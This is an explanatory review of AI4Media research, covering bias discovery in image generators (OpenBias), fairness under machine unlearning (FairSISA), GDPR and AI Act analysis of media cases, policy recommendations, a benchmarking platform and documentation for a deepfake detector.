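An audit like this can find only the biases that somebody thought to label. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024), a method the University of Trento developed with the company Picsart and others, looks for biases in image generators without a fixed list. A language model reads ordinary captions and proposes possible biases, each with a question and a set of possible answers. For "A person using a laptop", it might propose the person's gender or the laptop's brand. The generator then makes images from the captions, and a visual question-answering model answers the questions for each image and counts the answers.

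OpenBias treats a generator as unbiased if every answer is equally common. This standard is easy to measure but debatable, since few people would object if a generator drew more grey trains than pink ones.

Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, tended to produce yellow trains, Apple laptops and people in formal clothes. It generated only men for "A traffic officer leaning on a no turn sign" and only Black men for a caption about riding an elephant. For a caption about a small child hurrying towards a bus on a dirt road, it generated a Black child, which Halimi and colleagues read as a link between race and poverty. A picture editor might easily miss this kind of bias because each image looks unremarkable on its own.

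The counts are only as good as the model that answers the questions. The team compared its answers with those of FairFace, an established classifier of faces, on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL:

| Attribute | Accuracy against FairFace | Divergence on real photos | Divergence on Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.8% | 0 | 0.002 |
| Age | 72.3% | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| Race | 55.9% | 0.028 | 0.184 |

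Halimi and colleagues call the two models "highly aligned" because the divergence between their overall counts is low. All divergence figures here are for captions from COCO, a standard image collection. But overall counts can match even when many individual answers are wrong, if the errors cancel out. For race, the answering model disagreed with FairFace on 44% of the pictures, and even the counts diverged more than six times as much as on real photos. FairFace also makes mistakes, which may account for some of the disagreement. The findings on gender look fairly reliable, but someone should check those on race by eye.

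OpenBias was a highlighted paper at CVPR 2024, a leading computer vision conference, and its code is on GitHub. Several of the same researchers later published *GradBias* (2024), which also looks at how individual words in a prompt influence a bias.

Later work by other groups has found gaps in OpenBias. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 91.6% accuracy in detecting biases, against 31.1% for OpenBias, but it used its own benchmark, which includes details such as spiky hair that OpenBias was not built to find. *MineTheGap* (2025) rated a prompt about a hedgehog in a rattan basket as biased, while OpenBias found no bias there. OpenBias had considered the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the caption already mentioned them. *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025) looks for biases not listed in advance in image classifiers, without needing labelled data for each task, which is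 closer to what a media company would need for checking a moderation model.

### Equalized odds and forgetting

The last fairness method starts from a privacy problem. Suppose a newsroom trains a model on readers' comments to detect toxic ones, and a reader then asks the newsroom to delete their data. Removing the comments from the database doesn't remove their influence on the model, and retraining from scratch is expensive.

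An existing technique called SISA reduces the computation this takes. It splits the training data into several parts, or shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To remove a comment's influence, the newsroom retrains only the model whose shard contained it. *FairSISA*, an IBM study by Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023), examined whether splitting the data this way makes the result less fair.

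Their test was equalized odds, which requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Y is the true label (1 for toxic), Ŷ is the model's prediction, and A records whether the comment mentions a sensitive subject such as religion. The formula requires the model to catch toxic comments equally often in both groups (y = 1) and to wrongly flag harmless ones equally often (y = 0). A model that flagged every mention of a mosque would fail. Because the comments are grouped by what they mention rather than by who wrote them, the test can't detect whether the model treats Muslim readers worse when they write about football.

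Kadhe and colleagues trained small language models (BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT2) on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, using one, three, five or seven shards. Accuracy generally fell as the number of shards rose. Fairness varied without a clear pattern, but it was sometimes worse than with a single model, for example when BERT used three shards and the sensitive subject was religion.

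FairSISA corrects this by changing the models' verdicts without changing the models. It builds on a standard method that sets the probability of a final "toxic" verdict for each of the four combinations of original verdict and group. Linear programming, a common optimisation technique, finds the probabilities that satisfy equalized odds with the fewest errors.

Suppose the model catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones when they don't mention religion, but the figures are 82% and 18% when they do. The method can equalise them by reversing one in ten verdicts, chosen at random, on the comments that don't mention religion, so that both groups get 82% and 18%. This satisfies equalized odds, but it makes the verdicts less accurate for comments that don't mention religion without improving them for those that do.

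With several models voting, there are three ways to apply the repair:

- correct the final vote;
- correct each model's verdict and then take the vote;
- replace the vote with one larger optimisation, which sets a probability for every possible pattern of verdicts in each group.

Kadhe and colleagues prove that the larger optimisation makes the fewest errors of any rule that satisfies equalized odds using only the verdicts and the group. But in the experiments, correcting each model before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. One likely reason is that the proof assumes the probabilities are known, while in practice they must be estimated from limited data, and with seven shards the larger optimisation has 256 values to set.

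The larger optimisation did best in a separate test where one shard was balanced and the others were not. This could happen if a company put the data it expected to delete in particular shards.

The experiments trained models to allow data deletion but didn't delete any data, so the effect of actual deletions on fairness is still unknown. They also used SISA only for the final training on HateXplain. Deletion therefore wouldn't remove anything the language models had learned earlier, which matters for a publisher whose archive might be part of that earlier data. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), an earlier study of simpler models, found that training with SISA had no significant effect on fairness, so the problem may depend on the model and the data.

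FairSISA appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2023, without a link to code. Other researchers have since found a similar problem in image generators. *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* reports that some methods for removing explicit content can amplify existing biases. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* instead uses unlearning to reduce bias, by removing the influence of biased examples or features from image models. In a test on smile detection, this reduced the gender disparity by up to 97%, with little loss of accuracy.

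## Legal compliance, benchmarking and use in media organisations

Researchers at KU Leuven studied what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires of AI in the media. Readers rely on this law, for example, when they ask a newsroom to delete their comments. In *Initial analysis of the legal and ethical framework of trusted AI*, Dutkiewicz, Krack and colleagues (2022) explain the law's principles in plain language but stress that they are not giving legal guidance. In *Final analysis of the legal and ethical framework of trusted AI*, Dutkiewicz and Krack (2023) apply the principles to three invented media cases and to generative AI. They finished in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so parts of the analysis are now out of date.

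### Four questions about personal data

The GDPR applies only if a system processes personal data, meaning data about someone who is identified or could be. An IP address or a cookie can be enough. Whether someone could be identified depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved, so a dataset that is anonymous today may become personal later. Replacing names with codes doesn't make data anonymous if somebody can still reverse the codes. Dutkiewicz and colleagues write that one-way scrambling generally does. This seems too broad for email addresses, because anyone can scramble a list of likely addresses and look for matches.

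An organisation's responsibility depends on its role. A "controller" decides why and how to process the data, while a "processor" follows the controller's instructions. If a broadcaster commissions a recommender and specifies the data for it, the broadcaster is the controller and the developer is a processor. A developer that chooses the personal data itself becomes a controller. A supplier is neither if its software runs entirely on the newsroom's computers and the supplier has no access.

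The controller then needs a lawful basis both for training a model and for using it. The GDPR offers six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. A controller relying on legitimate interests has to identify a genuine interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. Processing biometric data for identification, or data on political opinions, health, religion and some other subjects, must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interests.

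Finally, the controller must check whether the processing is likely to create a high risk, for example because it covers sensitive data on a large scale. If so, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and safeguards, before the processing starts.

### The fact-checker's spreadsheet

Dutkiewicz and Krack's most detailed case concerns Sarah, who works for a fact-checking NGO and suspects that some hyperactive Twitter users belong to a disinformation campaign. She uses machine learning to analyse the data of 55,000 users and sorts more than 3,300 accounts by political affiliation. To be open about the method, the NGO publishes the raw data in Excel files. The story follows a real case about the research group EU DisinfoLab, which the Belgian data protection authority decided in January 2022.

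The tweets are personal data even though anyone can read them. The political labels are also sensitive data. Sarah can't control what people write in the tweets, so she should treat the whole collection as sensitive from the start. The NGO is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data.

Analysing the accounts and publishing the files are separate activities, and each needs a lawful basis. For publication, the NGO could try to rely on legitimate interests. Research on disinformation is a genuine interest, but publication probably fails the necessity test, because the NGO could explain its method by publishing pseudonymised data, or by giving access only to accredited journalists or to people who ask. The balancing test also weighs against publication, because someone who argues about politics on Twitter doesn't expect to appear in a public spreadsheet with a party label.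 Dutkiewicz and Krack conclude that publishing the raw files is disproportionate even if the aim is worthy.

The legality of the analysis is harder to settle. Dutkiewicz and Krack think Sarah could arguably use an exception for journalism or research, which would spare her from notifying 55,000 people individually. In return, the NGO would need to log its processing, publish a privacy policy, and adopt security measures such as pseudonymisation. They don't say which Article 9 condition would allow the political profiling. A real NGO would have to settle this first, since the safeguards wouldn't make the profiling lawful without such a condition.

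An impact assessment is also necessary because the study is large and political. The obligations continue after the study ends. Twitter expected researchers to respect later deletions, so they might have to remove a quoted tweet from a paper if its author deleted it. Dutkiewicz and Krack cite a survey in which 80% of Twitter users expected researchers to ask before publishing their posts, and more than 90% expected anonymity.

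### Recommenders and facial recognition

In the second case, Tom is developing a news recommender for a public broadcaster. It uses what people say they like and what they and similar users have read. Most of this is personal data, and the broadcaster is the controller. Dutkiewicz and Krack don't choose a lawful basis for processing it. Consent and the broadcaster's public task are the obvious candidates, but whether public task applies depends on how national law defines that task.

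The broadcaster should give every user a short account of why they see a story, with more detail available for each item. One option is a counterfactual explanation, which tells the user what would have changed the result, such as "If you had not read three articles about cycling, this one would not be here." This doesn't require the broadcaster to reveal how the model works.

Dutkiewicz and Krack also consider it likely that recommendations count as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people extra rights. This is doubtful for most news recommenders, because Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a badly chosen article on cycling, for example, is unlikely to have such effects.

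In the third case, a public broadcaster, AAB, wants to use facial recognition to find celebrities in its news archive. This is much riskier legally because comparing faces to identify people involves biometric data, so legitimate interest is not enough. Getting consent from everyone who appears in decades of footage is impractical, and the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" is too narrow to cover being filmed in the street.

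Dutkiewicz and Krack recommend an impact assessment, encryption, and storing photographs separately from the numerical templates made from them. But much of their discussion concerns police surveillance and Clearview AI, a company that collected billions of faces from the internet, and they do not say outright whether AAB may build its tool. The answer probably varies by country, because Article 85 of the GDPR lets member states exempt journalism from many of the regulation's rules, including Article 9, and they have done so to different degrees.

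### Generative AI

Personal data can enter a generative model through its training data or a user's prompt, and can appear in its answers. Developers can hardly ask millions of people for consent, so they mostly have to rely on legitimate interests. Dutkiewicz and Krack called it "extremely debatable" whether those interests outweigh people's rights. They also thought it would be difficult to erase one person's data from a trained model.

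Their main example is the Italian data protection authority's order of March 2023, which temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data. The authority alleged that OpenAI had not informed people properly, had no suitable lawful basis for training, produced inaccurate information about people and failed to protect minors. It lifted the order after OpenAI added privacy notices, age checks and a way to opt out of training. OpenAI also agreed to let people request the erasure of inaccurate information, but said that correcting it was technically impossible at the time.

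Copyright matters at least as much to publishers. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Several media organisations, including Reuters and France 24, therefore blocked OpenAI's web crawler. Material a newsroom generates with AI may have no copyright protection unless a person contributed enough creative work. Dutkiewicz and Krack pass on advice to edit such material before publication, because editing makes protection more likely.

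### The law since October 2023

The four questions still apply in late 2026, but the courts and regulators have answered some points that Dutkiewicz and Krack left open, including one about coded data. In *SRB v EDPS*, an EU agency had passed coded comments from investors to a consultancy. The EU's General Court ruled in April 2023 that whether these were personal data depended on the consultancy's point of view. The Court of Justice set this judgment aside in September 2025. It accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone, but held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. A broadcaster that sends coded viewing records to an outside developer should therefore mention such recipients in its privacy notice, even if the developer cannot identify viewers.

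In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for developing AI models, including training them, but only if each case passes the three tests. This supports Dutkiewicz and Krack's approach.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with changes to several proposals that Dutkiewicz and Krack described:

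| Subject | Proposal in October 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders on very large platforms | Parliament wanted to class them as high-risk | The adopted list of high-risk uses leaves them out |
| Facial recognition in public places | Parliament wanted a full ban on real-time use | Police may use it in specified serious cases |
| Databases of faces | Parliament wanted to ban indiscriminate scraping | The Act has banned untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV since February 2025 |
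| Foundation models | Parliament wanted the same duties for every provider | Since August 2025, providers have had basic duties, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks |
| Compensation for harm | The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive | The Commission withdrew it in 2025; revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The Act doesn't treat the media as a high-risk sector. *AI-generated journalism*, a study of what news readers expect from disclosure, explains that this leaves Article 50 on transparency as the main provision for newsrooms. AAB's archive tool may still count as high-risk, because the Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk and its definition arguably covers software that compares faces in footage with a reference database.

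Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it, though the requirements are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also be disclosed, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. VAUNET, the German private broadcasters' association, argues in *Transparency of media content generated by AI* that editorial control should also exempt broadcasters from labelling. The Act's wording limits this exception to text, so an editor's approval doesn't remove the duty to disclose a deepfake video.

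Under the Act as adopted, Article 50 and most high-risk rules apply from August 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules and give existing generators more time to add machine-readable marks. It also proposed changes to the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data and an explicit reference to legitimate interests for AI development. A media company should therefore check the August 2026 date against the current text of the Act before planning around it.

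### Policy recommendations

AI4Media also tried to influence policy. *Pilot Policy Recommendations for the use of AI in the Media Sector* (Krack, Dutkiewicz et al., 2022) drew on a survey with 150 responses from AI researchers and media professionals in 26 countries, and on a consultation with about 55 people. 58% of survey respondents said their organisation had no clear AI strategy, and only 13% followed or belonged to a code on AI ethics. The sample mixes researchers with media staff and averages fewer than six people per country, so it can't show how common these problems were in newsrooms.

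Their main requests to EU policymakers were:

- training for media professionals, and funding for joint work between media companies and AI laboratories;
- public datasets for research that comply with the GDPR;
- practical guidance on how the GDPR applies to AI in the media;
- standard procedures for auditing systems for bias, with certificates for those that pass;
- "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out early ideas under supervision;
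- a clear statement of how the AI Act treats the media.

The team also considered a European code of conduct for digital media, but Krack and colleagues advised against it. Existing codes already shared principles such as transparency and human oversight, and a general code would have to cover news, broadcasting and video games at once. In its summary, AI4Media instead suggests a practical guide for each type of use, or more certification.

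Workshops in 2023 tested these ideas. At a journalism conference, participants ranked their wishes, which included funding, access to data and transparency (Schjøtt Hansen and Krack, 2023). The focus had shifted by June 2024, when the team presented its near-final recommendations in Brussels. *AI4Media's Achievements and Impact on Society* (AI4Media, 2024) reports that the main message from the event was to enforce the new laws before adding more. The recommendations still included long-term funding and access to the data interfaces of large platforms. The final version, D2.6, was due to reach the Commission by the end of August 2024.

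The AI Act provides for sandboxes, and the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms. The project had asked for both, but they were already in the Commission's drafts before Krack and colleagues published their recommendations, so AI4Media shouldn't be credited with them. Certificates for fair media AI would have been a more distinctive contribution, but the AI Act doesn't create them.

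### The benchmarking platform

Certification would also need a way to test systems, such as the benchmarking platform built in Bucharest. It is based on CodaLab, open-source software for running machine learning competitions. An organiser sets a task, releases training data and keeps the correct answers for the test data secret. *Overview of Benchmarking Platforms and Software for Multimedia Applications* (Constantin, Torres Vega and Fliegel, 2023) distinguishes two types of submission, in which participants upload either their model's predictions or the algorithm itself.

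Either way, the platform can measure accuracy by comparing predictions with the secret answers. Reproducibility is easier to check when participants submit the algorithm. If they submit it in a container, which packages it with the other software it needs, the organiser can rerun it and see whether the result holds. Constantin and Dogariu (2022) recommend containers for this reason in *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications for the Media Industry*.

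The platform's more unusual feature is its support for measuring computational efficiency. A slightly better model may not be worth using if it needs ten times the computing power, and accuracy scores don't show this. According to Ionescu (2022), organisers can add efficiency measures to the platform. These comparisons are fair only if the algorithms run on the same hardware, since efficiency can't be measured from predictions alone. Ionescu adds that an organisation can install the platform on its own computers. A broadcaster could therefore test outside models on its archive without handing over the footage.

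The clearest evidence of use comes from ImageCLEF, a long-running series of academic competitions in image analysis. The prototype hosted its 2022 task on combining the outputs of several models. D4.6, the report on the final platform (AI4Media, 2024), presents ImageCLEF 2024 as the real-world example, and ImageCLEF announced that its 2025 edition would use the platform too. So the platform outlived the project's funding, at least for a year. ImageCLEF's use of the platform shows that the software can handle a real competition. It is weaker evidence that outsiders chose the platform, because Ionescu and Henning Müller, who both worked on it, also help to run ImageCLEF. It is no evidence that broadcasters chose it, and many of ImageCLEF's tasks are medical.

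### Documentation for Truly Media

The AI Act doesn't require the supplier of a newsroom's deepfake detector to explain how well it works, because this use isn't high-risk, so Deutsche Welle had to ask for the information. The broadcaster chose one of the nine AI services in the demonstrator version of Truly Media, CERTH's MeVer deepfake detector, for a trial of better documentation. IBM and CERTH had also audited the detector for fairness. It gives a probability that each face in a video is fake, and another for the whole video.

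DW Innovation describes how the partners wrote three documents for different readers:

| Document | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, for AI specialists | CERTH | Intended use, datasets, performance measures, factors that affect performance, and caveats |
| Governance document, for managers and curious users | Deutsche Welle and CERTH | The same information in plain language, plus tasks the service can't do, its behaviour under attack, and short notes on law, privacy, fairness and sustainability |
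| User guide, for journalists | A business manager at ATC | How to read the results, why false alarms and misses occur, how to get the best analysis, and how long it takes |

CERTH first wrote the technical card to Deutsche Welle's requirements, and the two partners then rewrote it section by section, adding explanations where a manager would not understand it. IBM and CERTH tested the detector's resistance to attack with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and the results went into the model card and the governance document. Deutsche Welle and IBM wrote a separate guide to robustness for managers, based on security problems a media company might face.

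ATC put the information in a menu section of Truly Media called "Transparent AI" and behind a link beside the detector's results. The link is probably more useful, since a journalist needs to know what a score of, say, 80% means on receiving it.

DW Innovation reports no reactions from journalists or managers, so it isn't known whether the guide changed how anyone interpreted a score. It also doesn't say whether the fairness notes give the audit's figures, such as the gap in false alarms between age groups. Its lessons come from the people who made the documents. They found the work slow because the developer, the platform operator and the broadcaster had to cooperate, and they had trouble fitting complex information into a clear interface.

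Another CERTH tool, RINE, which detects AI-generated images, has come closer to everyday newsroom use. AI4Media reports that it is now part of the Fake News Debunker, a browser plugin with more than 130,000 users, and that the news agency AFP has used it to debunk false images. The plugin has many other functions, so the number of journalists who have used RINE may be much smaller.
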